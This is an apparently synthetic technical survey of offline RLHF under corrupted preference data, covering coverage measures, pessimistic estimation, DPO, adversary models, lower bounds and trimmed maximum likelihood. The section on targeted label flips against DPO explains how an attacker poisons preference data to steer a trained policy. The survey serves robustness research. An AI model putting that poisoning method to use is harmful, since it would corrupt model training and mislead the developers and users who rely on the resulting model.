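# Corruption-robust guarantees for offline reinforcement learning from human feedback

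## What does offline learning from human preferences try to guarantee?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a system when nobody can write down a numerical score for good behavior. People compare two attempts at the same task, such as two answers from a language model, and record which one they prefer. An algorithm turns these records into a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the offline version, the algorithm gets a fixed dataset of comparisons and cannot ask for more. This is common because human judgments are slow and costly to collect.

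The theory of offline RLHF tries to bound how much reward a policy can lose when it is learned from a fixed set of human comparisons. Some comparisons may be wrong, and an adversary may have altered a fraction ε of them (the corruption fraction). Guarantees for corrupted data build on those for clean data and add a term that grows with ε.

### The data and the reward

Each of the dataset's n records contains two trajectories, τ⁰ and τ¹, and a preference label y, which is 1 if a person preferred τ¹ and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. The trajectories come from "behavior policies", such as an earlier version of the model.

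Almost every result assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each trajectory has a true reward r⋆(τ), which nobody observes, and

P(y = 1) = σ(r⋆(τ¹) − r⋆(τ⁰)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

If the two trajectories have equal rewards, the label is equally likely to favor either one. A reward difference of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Uncorrupted labels therefore often favor the worse trajectory, so a surprising label doesn't prove tampering. Because the probabilities depend only on differences in reward, adding 10 to every trajectory's reward changes none of them, and the labels can't reveal absolute rewards. As Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*, the model also rules out circular preferences, where someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

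Most of the theory also assumes that rewards are linear. A known function φ maps each trajectory to a vector of numbers, called its trajectory features, and r⋆(τ) = φ(τ)ᵀθ⋆ for an unknown vector θ⋆ of length at most B. Learning the reward then means estimating θ⋆. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) suggests that for a language model, φ could be the output of the network with its last layer removed.

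The results cover two models. In a linear bandit, the policy receives a prompt s and picks one response a, and then the episode ends. The feature vector φ(s, a) has d entries and norm at most 1. In a linear Markov decision process (MDP), the larger model, the policy makes H choices in a row, and each choice affects the next state. The reward at step h is φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h, and the probability of each next state is also linear in φ(s, a). *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear MDP and represents a trajectory by concatenating its H feature vectors. The reward then has dH unknown parameters, which is 200 when d = 10 and H = 20.

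### The suboptimality gap

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π. The suboptimality gap of a learned policy π̂ against a comparison policy π† is

gap = J(π†) − J(π̂).

The comparison policy can be any policy one would like to match, not only the best possible one. In a typical theorem, the gap is at most a coverage factor times an estimation error, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. On clean data, the estimation error shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The coverage factor depends on which trajectories people compared, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

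### Why coverage decides the outcome

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then A has reward 0, and the rewards of B and C are the two entries of θ⋆. If B has reward 0.5 and people only compared A with B, the labels have the same distribution whether C has reward 2 or −2.

Any algorithm picks C with some probability p. If C is worth 2, the expected loss against the best response is at least 1.5(1 − p). If C is worth −2, the loss is at least 2.5p. These bounds are equal at p = 0.375, where both are about 0.94. So every algorithm has an expected loss of at least about 0.94 in one of the two cases, even with a billion clean comparisons. But an algorithm can match B by always picking it. Guarantees are therefore stated relative to a comparison policy and depend on whether the data cover that policy.

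Coverage also affects the rate of learning. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for every method that sees only comparisons sampled from the starting policy. The construction uses d responses with unrelated features, and the total absolute error in θ⋆ is at least of order d√(C/n). C measures how badly the starting policy can cover the target, and it grows like e^R, where R limits the distance between the two policies' parameters. At R = 5, poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed by roughly 150.

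### Measuring coverage

Let x = φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰) be the difference in features between the two trajectories in a comparison, and let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be the average of xxᵀ over the data. Σ measures how much information the comparisons carry about each direction of θ⋆.

**Uniform coverage** requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be at least ξ > 0, so the data provide at least a fixed amount of information about every direction. Mandal and colleagues scale ξ by a bound on the length of the features, which makes no difference when that bound is 1.

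**Relative condition number (κ).** Fix a baseline policy, and let S(π) be the average of (φ(τ) − φ(τ′))(φ(τ) − φ(τ′))ᵀ when τ comes from π and τ′ from the baseline. Then

κ(π) = the maximum over vectors w of wᵀS(π)w / wᵀΣw.

This compares how much π uses each direction with how much information the data contain about that direction. A direction that π never uses causes no problem, even if the data contain no information about it.

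The **generalized coverage ratio** of a policy π is ν(π) = m(π)ᵀM⁻²m(π), where m(π) is the average feature vector under π and M is the average of (φ(τ⁰) + φ(τ¹))(φ(τ⁰) + φ(τ¹))ᵀ over the data.

**All-policy coverage (κ_Π)** takes the worst case over the whole class Π of policies that training could produce. By contrast, κ(π) and ν(π) are single-policy measures, which concern only the policy one wants to match, and ξ concerns only the data. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, define κ_Π as the largest relative condition number of any policy in Π, with each policy serving as its own baseline.

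If a share q of the comparisons in the three-response example are between C and A, and the rest are between B and A, then Σ and M are both the diagonal matrix with entries 1 − q and q, because A has zero features. With A as the baseline, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| κ, always choose B | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1 |
| κ, always choose C | 10 | 100 | infinite |
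| ν, always choose B | 1.23 | 1.02 | 1 |
| ν, always choose C | 100 | 10,000 | infinite |
| κ_Π, all policies over A, B, C | 5.6 | 50.5 | infinite |

The worst policy for κ_Π is one that splits its choices evenly between B and C, since it depends on the difference between them. When comparisons with C become rare, ξ and κ_Π deteriorate, but a single-policy guarantee is nearly unaffected if B is a good response.

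ν is not always a harsher version of κ, though it looks like one in the table. If we add a fourth response D with features (0, −1), a policy that picks C and D with equal probability has average features (0, 0). Its ν is therefore 0, but its κ at q = 10% is still 10. As Mandal and colleagues acknowledge, neither assumption implies the other in general, so the bounds that rest on them are hard to rank.

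In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include a reward at every step, it is often enough for the data to cover each step separately. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows that learning from comparisons of whole trajectories can require the data to cover whole trajectories too. This is a stronger requirement. Over H steps, each action can be at most C times likelier under the target policy than in the data, while some whole trajectory is C^H times likelier, which is 1,024 times for C = 2 and H = 10. The paper also proves that with step-by-step coverage alone, the learned policy can fall short of the target policy by an amount that does not shrink as comparisons are added, even if the true reward is a sum of step rewards. Linear rewards can reduce the problem, because data on one trajectory also provide information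 about others with similar features.

### Pessimism on clean data

The obvious method is to estimate θ⋆ by maximum likelihood and choose the policy with the highest estimated reward. This works under uniform coverage. In a bandit, the gap is at most twice the distance between the estimate θ̂ and θ⋆, because feature vectors have length at most 1.

Without uniform coverage, a policy based on maximum likelihood can fail badly. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of the first response with the second, one of the second with the third, and none involving the fourth, which is the best. With probability about 0.27, the person making the single comparison prefers the second response to the third, although its reward is lower by 1. Maximum likelihood then overrates a feature that the first two responses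 share, and the policy usually chooses one of them. The expected gap from the best response stays above 0.1 however large n becomes. The data still contain the information needed to avoid this, because the fourth response differs from the third by exactly the feature vector that separates the first from the second, a pair that people compared n − 1 times.

The remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable reward still consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues' version has three steps.

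1. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂.
2. Keep every θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ Γ², where Σ now comes from the observed comparisons and λ > 0 is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The radius Γ is a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²), which is large enough for the set to contain θ⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ. The curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed rewards.
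3. Give each policy its lowest value over this set, measured relative to a baseline feature vector v, and return the policy whose lowest value is highest.

For linear rewards the minimum has a closed form. If u(π) is the average features of π minus v, the pessimistic value is

Ĵ(π) = u(π)ᵀθ̂ − Γ√(u(π)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u(π)).

This is the estimated reward minus a penalty for relying on directions that the data cover poorly. In the three-response example with q = 10%, suppose the estimates are 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C, with Γ = 0.2 and λ negligible. Plain maximum likelihood picks C. The penalties are 0.21 for B and 0.63 for C, so the pessimistic values are 0.29 and 0.17, and a pessimistic method that must choose one response picks B. With about four times as many comparisons, Γ would halve, and the choice would switch to C if the estimates stayed the same.

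The proof is short and explains why single-policy coverage suffices. Measure J from the same baseline and split the gap into three parts:

J(π†) − J(π̂) = [J(π†) − Ĵ(π†)] + [Ĵ(π†) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The last is at most zero because Ĵ is a minimum over a set that contains θ⋆. What remains involves only the comparison policy, and it is at most twice that policy's penalty:

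gap ≤ 2Γ√(u(π†)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u(π†)).

In the example this gives 0.42 against B and 1.26 against C. Zhou and colleagues restate the bound in terms of the relative condition number as gap ≤ 2√3 · Γ√(dκ(π†)), provided λ is at least of order (d/n)log(n/δ). Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound of order √(d/n) times the coverage factor, so no method can improve the worst-case gap on clean data by more than a constant factor.

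Without the baseline v, the bound can be worthless. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second coordinate, so with v = 0 the penalty for either response grows without limit as λ shrinks. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the choice between them because both responses share it. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v. Zhou and colleagues instead use the average features of a baseline policy, chosen to make κ small, which seems more principled.

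Zhan and colleagues extend the idea beyond linear rewards. Their confidence set contains every reward function whose likelihood on the data is close to the maximum, and the learned policy again maximizes its worst-case advantage over a baseline. For linear rewards, this recovers the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. If the baseline is the policy that generated the data, the learned policy does at least as well as the baseline whenever the confidence set contains the true reward. The search over policies and rewards is computationally hard in general, so the practical version replaces the confidence-set constraint with a penalty term.

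### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model. It starts from a common training objective, which rewards a policy π but charges it for moving away from a starting policy π₀:

maximize E[r⋆(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) over responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the strength of the charge. The solution is

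π⋆(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp(r⋆(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r⋆(s, a) = β log(π⋆(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) + β log Z(s).

Z(s) would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response and a⁻ for the other, the negative log-likelihood of the labels becomes the DPO loss:

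L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log[π(a⁺ | s)/π₀(a⁺ | s)] − β log[π(a⁻ | s)/π₀(a⁻ | s)]), summed over the n comparisons.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a policy doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves the probability of the other. The expression inside σ is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.14, so the policy implies a 53% chance of the observed label.

The loss simplifies further for log-linear policies, where π_θ(a | s) is proportional to exp(θᵀφ(s, a)) and π₀ belongs to the same class with parameter θ₀. The normalizing terms cancel again, and the expression inside σ becomes β(θ − θ₀)ᵀ(φ(s, a⁺) − φ(s, a⁻)). Minimizing the loss is then logistic regression on feature differences, with β(θ − θ₀) as the unknown vector. Reward learning in the linear bandit is the same regression with θ⋆ as the unknown. Zhou and colleagues build their analysis on the fact that any bound on the error of logistic regression,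 with clean or corrupted labels, yields a bound for both approaches.

But the coverage factors differ. Plain DPO returns the fitted policy with no penalty for uncertainty, so the proof has to account for any policy the fit could return. Zhou and colleagues' bound for DPO is proportional to B · Γ · √κ_Π, and they compare against π⋆, the solution of the KL-regularized objective, which may earn less than the best policy. In the example with three responses, if nobody compared C with anything, the loss does not depend on the second entry of θ, and a policy that almost always picks C can fit the data perfectly.

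Song and colleagues prove that DPO cannot guarantee any performance without broad coverage, which means that no policy gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability under π₀. RLHF that generates fresh responses during training, without new human labels, needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of π₀. Zhou and colleagues cite the result as showing that the dependence on κ_Π is necessary. This somewhat overstates the result, because Song and colleagues define coverage by probabilities, while κ_Π is based on features. When responses share features, κ_Π can be finite even if the data omit some responses entirely.

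### Symbols that change meaning between papers

Here ε is always the corruption fraction, κ the relative condition number, γ the curvature constant and β the strength of the KL penalty. Notation differs across the papers. Mandal and colleagues also use ε for corruption, but they write α for the relative condition number and use κ for a bound on the inverse slope of the logistic function, which corresponds to 1/γ. Zhou and colleagues write α for the corruption fraction and ε for a privacy parameter, so their √α is √ε here. Zhan and colleagues also use κ for the inverse slope, and ε for the accuracy the learner aims for. Kim and colleagues write γ where DPO papers usually write β.

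## What can an adversary change, and how much harm can no method prevent?

On clean data, the loss shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, provided the data cover the policy one wants to match. Corruption adds a loss that more comparisons cannot remove. The minimum size of this added loss depends on what the adversary can change and what the adversary knows.

### Four corruption models

The weakest model of corruption is random flipping, in which each label is reversed at random, independently of the others, with a probability ρ that is usually known. A response with a true win rate of w then has an expected observed win rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)w, so at ρ = 10% a win rate of 55% becomes 54%. As long as ρ is below one half, the better response still wins more often, and if ρ is known, the learner can solve for w. But the error of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ρ), so the same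 accuracy takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons at ρ = 10% and 25 times as many at ρ = 40%.

Randomized response, a privacy technique, also flips answers at random. It reverses each answer with a known probability, so no recorded answer reveals for certain what the person chose. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) note in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that their results for labels protected this way also hold for random flips.

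*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger model, Huber contamination of labels. Each label comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary bad distribution with probability ε. The learner doesn't know the bad distribution, which can differ from one comparison to the next. An adversary who knows the true rewards can therefore make every bad label favor the worse response. But labels are corrupted at random, and the adversary cannot react to the labels people gave. Random flipping at rate ε is the special case in which the bad distribution is the true one with the probabilities of the two labels swapped.

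Zhou and colleagues' joint analysis of RLHF and DPO uses strong contamination of labels, in which the adversary inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to εn labels to any value. A worst-case guarantee must also hold if the adversary knows the true rewards and the learning algorithm. Huber contamination also corrupts about εn labels, but these are scattered across the dataset, whereas a strong adversary can concentrate all its changes on one pair of responses.

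The most powerful adversary has the same knowledge and can rewrite whole records, including the trajectory features. Mandal and colleagues study this case, letting an attacker inspect the data and arbitrarily modify up to εn records. This is strong contamination, although they name their model after Huber. Their bounds therefore apply to a harder problem than bounds for Huber contamination of labels.

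### How 1% of the labels can invert a choice

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and 1,000 of them are between the same two responses, A and B. B is better and wins 55% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a reward advantage of about 0.2. Clean data would contain about 550 wins for B. An adversary who reverses 100 of those wins has altered 1% of the dataset but 10% of the labels on this pair. B now wins only about 45% of the comparisons, so its estimated advantage is about −0.2. A learner who trusts the labels picks A and gets about 0.2 less reward than B would have given.

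A learner that allows for corruption cannot reliably do better, because clean data would also typically contain 450 wins if A were better by 0.2. If the learner picks B with probability s, the expected loss is 0.2(1 − s) when B is better and 0.2s when A is better, so at least one of the two is 0.1 or more. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the number of labels the adversary can change grows with the dataset. With 10 million comparisons, 1% is 100,000 labels.

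The four models have very different effects on this pair.

| Corruption at 1% | What the adversary knows | What can change | Lowest expected win rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flipping | Nothing | Labels that chance selects | 54.9% |
| Huber contamination of labels | At most the pairs and the true rewards | Labels that chance selects | 54.45% |
| Strong contamination of labels | The whole dataset | Any 100 labels | 45% |
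| Strong contamination of labels and features | The whole dataset | Any 100 records | 45% |

Huber contamination at 1% corrupts only about 10 of the 1,000 labels on this pair, and B stays ahead. An adversary limited to Huber contamination would need ε above about 9% to reverse the choice. The last two rows give the same result because reversing labels is the most efficient way to damage a pair that people compared often. Rewriting features matters more for pairs that people rarely or never compared.

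When random flips and an adversary both act on the same data, their order matters. If privacy flips at ρ = 25% come first, B's expected win rate falls from 55% to 52.5%, and the adversary needs to reverse only a little over 25 wins to put A ahead. If the adversary has to act before the flips, it needs to reverse a little over 50. The two counts differ by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ), which is 2 here. Weng and colleagues find the same factor in their bounds for Huber contamination, and known lower bounds for estimating an average show that it is unavoidable.

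### Why the loss scales as ε divided by coverage

Let q be the pair's share of the data. Reversing εn wins among qn comparisons lowers the win rate by ε/q. In the example, that is 0.01/0.10, or 10 percentage points.

Suppose B wins with probability 1/2 + Δ in one case and 1/2 − Δ in another. An adversary can make the first case look like the second if 2Δ is at most ε/q. The logistic function has slope 1/4 at zero, so a win rate of 1/2 + Δ corresponds to a reward advantage of about 4Δ. The largest advantage an adversary can hide is therefore about 2ε/q, and every learner loses at least half of it, ε/q, in one of the two cases. If the adversary may act in both cases, it can make B's win rate look like 50% in both, and the unavoidable loss doubles.

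With ε = 1%, ε/q is 0.02 for a pair that makes up half of the data (q = 0.5) and 0.5 for a pair that makes up 2% (q = 0.02). If q is at most ε, the adversary can set every label on the pair, and only the range of possible rewards limits the loss.

The share q is a simple case of the coverage measure ξ. If each pair's feature difference has length 1 and lies along its own direction, then the eigenvalues of Σ are the shares of the pairs, and ξ is the share of the rarest pair. The unavoidable loss is then of order ε/ξ, and robust methods come close to this rate when ξ is positive.

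The ratio also appears when the learner knows the rewards and an adversary tampers with the transitions between states, a problem that Ye, He and colleagues (2024) study in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*. They measure corruption by its total size C over T trajectories and prove that the loss can be at least of order C/T divided by a coverage coefficient. Here C/T, the average corruption per trajectory, plays the role of ε.

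### A lower bound that grows with the number of features

A dataset cannot cover many directions well at once. If it must cover d separate actions, at least one of them gets a fraction q ≤ 1/d of the data, so ε/q is at least dε.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data record rewards instead of preferences. In a linear MDP with d features and H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order dHε under strong contamination, however large the dataset. The bound holds even if the learner decides in advance how often the data include each action.

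The proof uses an MDP with d state-action pairs, each with its own feature. The example below uses d = 20, ε = 1% and 10,000 records.

1. One combination makes up at most 1/d of the data, here 5%, or 500 records. Call it the rare action.
2. In world one, a different action pays 1 with probability dε/2 = 0.1, and everything else pays nothing.
3. World two is the same, except that the rare action pays 1 with probability dε = 0.2.
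4. Data from world two contain about 500 × 0.2 = 100 payments on the rare action, which is exactly the adversary's budget. The adversary sets them all to zero, and the dataset now looks as if it came from world one.

A policy that spends a share s of its time on the rare action and the rest on the other rewarding action loses 0.1s per step in world one and 0.1(1 − s) in world two. In at least one of them, it therefore loses at least 0.05 per step, which equals dε/4. The states form a tree that a policy can descend in roughly H/2 steps, after which it can repeat a rewarding action until the episode ends, and this gives the factor H. (The rare action must also be repeatable. At least half of the actions in the tree are, so choosing the rarest among those changes only the constant.) Because the numbers of records and rewards vary by chance, the theorem guarantees the loss only with probability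 1/4.

The adversary in this proof changes only the recorded rewards. Zhang and colleagues add that it doesn't need to see the dataset, since it can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as erasing every reward for the rare action. So the harm comes mostly from the adversary's ability to concentrate changes in one place, and much less from inspecting the data. The dε bound does not apply to Huber contamination of labels, which rules out concentration because every label has the same chance ε of being corrupted.

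The dependence on d is unusual, because in robust mean estimation the error from corruption need not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner having to estimate d separate average rewards from one mixed dataset. An adversary who targets only one of these rewards can corrupt a fraction dε of the data about it. When d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 features at 1% corruption, no useful guarantee is possible in the worst case.

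### From rewards to preferences

Zhou and colleagues argue by reduction that this lower bound carries over to RLHF, because learning from preferences is at least as hard as learning from rewards. Anyone with reward data can pair up the records, turn each pair into a preference label, and run a preference-based algorithm on the result. If that algorithm beat the lower bound, it would also beat the bound for rewards, which is impossible. Pairing halves the number of samples, and each altered record corrupts at most one comparison, so ε at most doubles. The hard case needs only corrupted rewards, so the bound applies when the adversary can change labels but not features.

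Zhou and colleagues give this argument in outline. A full proof would have to show that the manufactured labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the 0-or-1 rewards in the construction above do not guarantee. For a single choice, however, one can derive the result directly. Take a baseline response with reward 0 and d other responses with separate features. Each comparison involves two responses, so the rarest of the d appears in at most a fraction 2/d of the data. Let the remaining responses be clearly worse than the baseline, so the learner must choose between the baseline and the rare response. The two-case argument with q = 2/d then gives an unavoidable loss of about dε/2.

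Zhou and colleagues also conjecture that the factor 1/ξ in front of ε is optimal under uniform coverage. Their reasoning covers the best case, where ξ is as large as possible. If feature differences have length at most 1, then ξ is at most 1/d, and at ξ = 1/d, ε/ξ equals the lower bound's dε. For smaller ξ, the two-case argument applied to a pair with share ξ gives a loss of order ε/ξ, so the conjecture appears to be correct.

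The role of the curvature constant γ is less settled. Upper bounds for preferences contain a factor 1/γ, and the lower bound from reward data does not, but some dependence on γ seems real. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 0, 3 and 2.6, and people compared B and C only with A. B beats A 95.3% of the time. If an adversary reverses 4% of the labels on that pair, the win rate drops to 91.3%, which corresponds to a reward of about 2.35. The estimate for B has moved by 0.65, and C now looks better than B. Between two responses of nearly equal reward, the same 4% would move the estimate by only 0.16, because the logistic function is steeper there.

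### When coverage is thin or missing

Without coverage, no guarantee is possible even on clean data, and corruption extends this to policies that the data cover thinly. In the previous section's example with three responses, B has reward 0.5, 1% of the records compare C with A, and the other 99% compare B with A. At ε = 1%, the adversary can choose every label that involves C. Those labels then carry no reliable information, so a careful learner has to treat C as if nobody had compared it. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on uniform coverage becomes empty when ε exceeds ξ.

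B is almost unaffected. If the dataset has 10,000 comparisons, then 9,900 involve B, and reversing 100 of those lowers its win rate against A from 62.2% to 61.2%. Its estimated reward falls from 0.50 to 0.46. A guarantee relative to B can therefore still hold, provided the method also avoids choosing C because of labels that the adversary may have written. Pessimism can achieve this if the learner knows ε.

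An adversary who can rewrite features makes the problem harder, since the learner can no longer trust the record of what people compared. If nobody compared C with anything, an adversary who can change only labels cannot make C look good, because no label involves it. But one who can replace 100 whole records can insert 100 comparisons that C wins. The data then appear to cover C, so a pessimistic method that computes its penalty from them will penalize C too little.

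### The distance between ε and √ε

Under uniform coverage, the lower and upper bounds agree, or nearly agree, on how the loss depends on ε. With only single-policy coverage and strong contamination, the lower bound is of order ε, but the upper bounds of Zhang and colleagues for rewards and of Zhou and colleagues for preferences are of order √ε. The relative difference is large when corruption is rare. If a cleanup reduces ε from 1% to 0.01%, a loss of order ε falls by a factor of 100, and a loss of order √ε by a factor of 10.

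An example with a single pair of responses, A and B, shows where the two rates differ. Suppose the comparison policy always picks B and a share q of the data compares B with A, so that κ = 1/q. Ignoring constants, concentrated flips cause harm of ε/q, while the √ε bounds allow harm of up to √(ε/q). At ε = 1%, the values are as follows.

| Share q of the data | ε/q | √(ε/q) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
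| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 4% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |

The square root comes from how the proofs measure error. They first bound the average squared error over the whole dataset. An adversary who concentrates on a pair with share q causes an error of about ε/q on that pair, which adds q(ε/q)² = ε²/q to the average. The worst choice is q = ε, where the average squared error is ε and its square root is √ε. The proofs then use κ to convert this root into a loss for the comparison policy. But in this worst case the adversary uses the whole budget on a pair that makes up only a share ε of the data, and the comparison policy may rely on pairs with much better coverage. The average absolute error, by contrast, is q × ε/q = ε for every q. This suggests that part of the gap comes from the analysis rather than the adversary's power, at least in simple cases like this one.

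The question is unresolved for linear features in general. Zhang and colleagues suspect that progress needs a new penalty for uncertainty. They simulated two existing penalties on a million records with three features and 1% corruption. A penalty proportional to ε stayed close to the largest possible error while coverage was good but grew rapidly as one direction lost coverage. Their own penalty, proportional to √ε, stayed bounded under poor coverage but was too large under good coverage. Zhou and colleagues still reported the mismatch in 2025.

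Two results of order ε exist for related problems. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) studies learning from rewards and measures corruption by its total size ζ, which the learner has to know. Under single-policy coverage, the corruption term in its bound is proportional to ζ/n, and for linear MDPs this term matches the known lower bound. If no altered record contributes more than 1 to ζ, then ζ/n is at most ε.

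In the other result, which concerns preferences, Weng and colleagues reanalyze SquareχPO, a DPO-style method with a squared loss, under Huber contamination of labels. The original analysis gave a corruption term of order √ε under single-policy coverage, and theirs gives order ε without changing the algorithm. This works because Huber contamination shifts the expected win rate of any pair by at most ε, so the squared error from corruption is at most of order ε² everywhere. No method can improve on order ε, since even estimating a single average from contaminated labels has an error of that size, so the dependence on ε is settled for Huber contamination of labels. For strong contamination under single-policy coverage, preference learning still has a gap between ε and √ε.

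### Targeted label flips against DPO

Lower bounds describe the worst dataset and the worst true reward, so a given dataset may be much harder to exploit. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) ask how many labels an attacker must reverse to steer DPO toward a particular policy. They study log-linear policies and an attacker who can reverse existing labels but cannot add or edit records.

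Reversing a label shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a vector that depends on the two responses and on β, but not on the current policy. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, this shift has length at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the policy the attacker wants. Because g is a sum over all comparisons, its length normally grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and so does the required number of flips. This is consistent with the theory, which measures corruption as a fraction of the dataset rather than as a number of labels.

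The paper also proves conditions under which no set of K flips can succeed. They hold more easily when individual comparisons have small effects that point in different directions. A dataset with many near-duplicate comparisons is easier to exploit because the effects of the flips add up. The conditions cover one target policy at a time, so meeting them does not limit how much reward the same K flips could destroy in some other way. Failing them doesn't mean that an attack exists, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

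In a small test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Yang and colleagues reversed 7 labels, or 14%. They report that the resulting policy was about 19 times farther from the policy trained on clean data than from the target policy. The test shows that the effect occurs with features from real preference data. It is weak evidence of how often an attacker could succeed, because they chose target policies that they knew a small set of flips could reach.

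## How can a reward function be estimated from corrupted comparisons?

Learning a linear reward from comparisons is logistic regression on the feature differences x, with unknown parameter θ⋆. Each record in the dataset contains a label z, which differs from the person's own label y if an adversary reversed it. The goal is to find an estimate θ̂ that is close to θ⋆ even when up to εn of the n records are corrupted.

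Maximum likelihood chooses the θ at which the records' log-likelihood gradients sum to zero, unless a limit on the length of θ rules that point out. Each record contributes the gradient (z − σ(xᵀθ))x, which is short when θ already predicts the label well and almost as long as x when the label is very surprising. Reversing a label changes its record's gradient by a vector as long as x. An adversary who can also rewrite x can make the gradient far longer, so altered features call for more protection than altered labels.

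### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Trimmed maximum likelihood fits the model to the best-fitting fraction 1 − ε of the data and ignores the rest:

maximize Σ_{i∈S} log P_θ(z_i | x_i) over θ and over all sets S of (1 − ε)n records.

Mandal and colleagues use trimmed maximum likelihood estimation to learn the reward from one half of the dataset, and keep the other half for learning the policy. Trying every set S is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ of them with 1,000 records and ε = 1%. They therefore use an alternating procedure that Awasthi, Das and colleagues developed in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Generalized Linear Model* (2022).

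1. Start with θ̂ = 0.
2. Keep the (1 − ε)n records whose labels are most probable under θ̂.
3. Refit θ̂ to the kept records by maximum likelihood, with its length limited to √(Hd).
4. Stop if the log-likelihood of the kept records improved by less than η = ε². Otherwise return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 never lower the log-likelihood, and every round except the last raises it by at least ε². Because the log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, the procedure ends after at most order L/ε² rounds, where L is an upper bound on the norm of the features.

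To illustrate the steps, suppose people compared response B with response A 100 times and response C with A 100 times. A has reward 0, and the rewards of B and C are unknown. Their true values are 2.20 for B and 0 for C, and in the clean data B won 90 times and C won 50 times. The adversary may alter 10% of the 200 labels and reverses 20 of B's wins, which leaves B with 70 wins and 30 losses. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimation then gives B a reward of log(70/30) = 0.85.

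In round 1, every label has probability 1/2 under θ̂ = 0, so the 20 records to drop are chosen arbitrarily. Suppose the dropped records have the same mix as the data, with 7 wins and 3 losses for B and 5 wins and 5 losses for C. The refit gives 0.85 for B and 0 for C.

In round 2, the probability is 30% for each of B's losses, 50% for each of C's labels and 70% for each of B's wins. The procedure drops 20 of B's losses. The remaining 70 wins and 10 losses give B a reward of log 7 = 1.95, much closer to the truth. Another round would again drop 20 of B's losses, so the fit stops improving and the procedure ends.

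Trimming did well here because the adversary made a strong preference look weak. The same two rounds give worse results on other versions of the dataset.

| What the adversary did | Ordinary estimates (B, C) | Trimmed estimates after round 2 (B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed 20 of B's wins | 0.85, 0 | 1.95, 0 |
| Nothing | 2.20, 0 | length limit, 0 |
| Reversed 20 of C's losses | 2.20, 0.85 | length limit, 1.25 |

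On the clean data, B's 10 honest losses are the least probable labels, so the procedure drops all of them. B then wins every remaining comparison, and its estimated reward rises until θ reaches its length limit. In the last row, trimming also removes 10 of C's remaining losses, which compounds the effect of the adversary's corruption. The procedure removes labels because they are improbable, and when those labels are honest, removing them exaggerates the estimated preferences.

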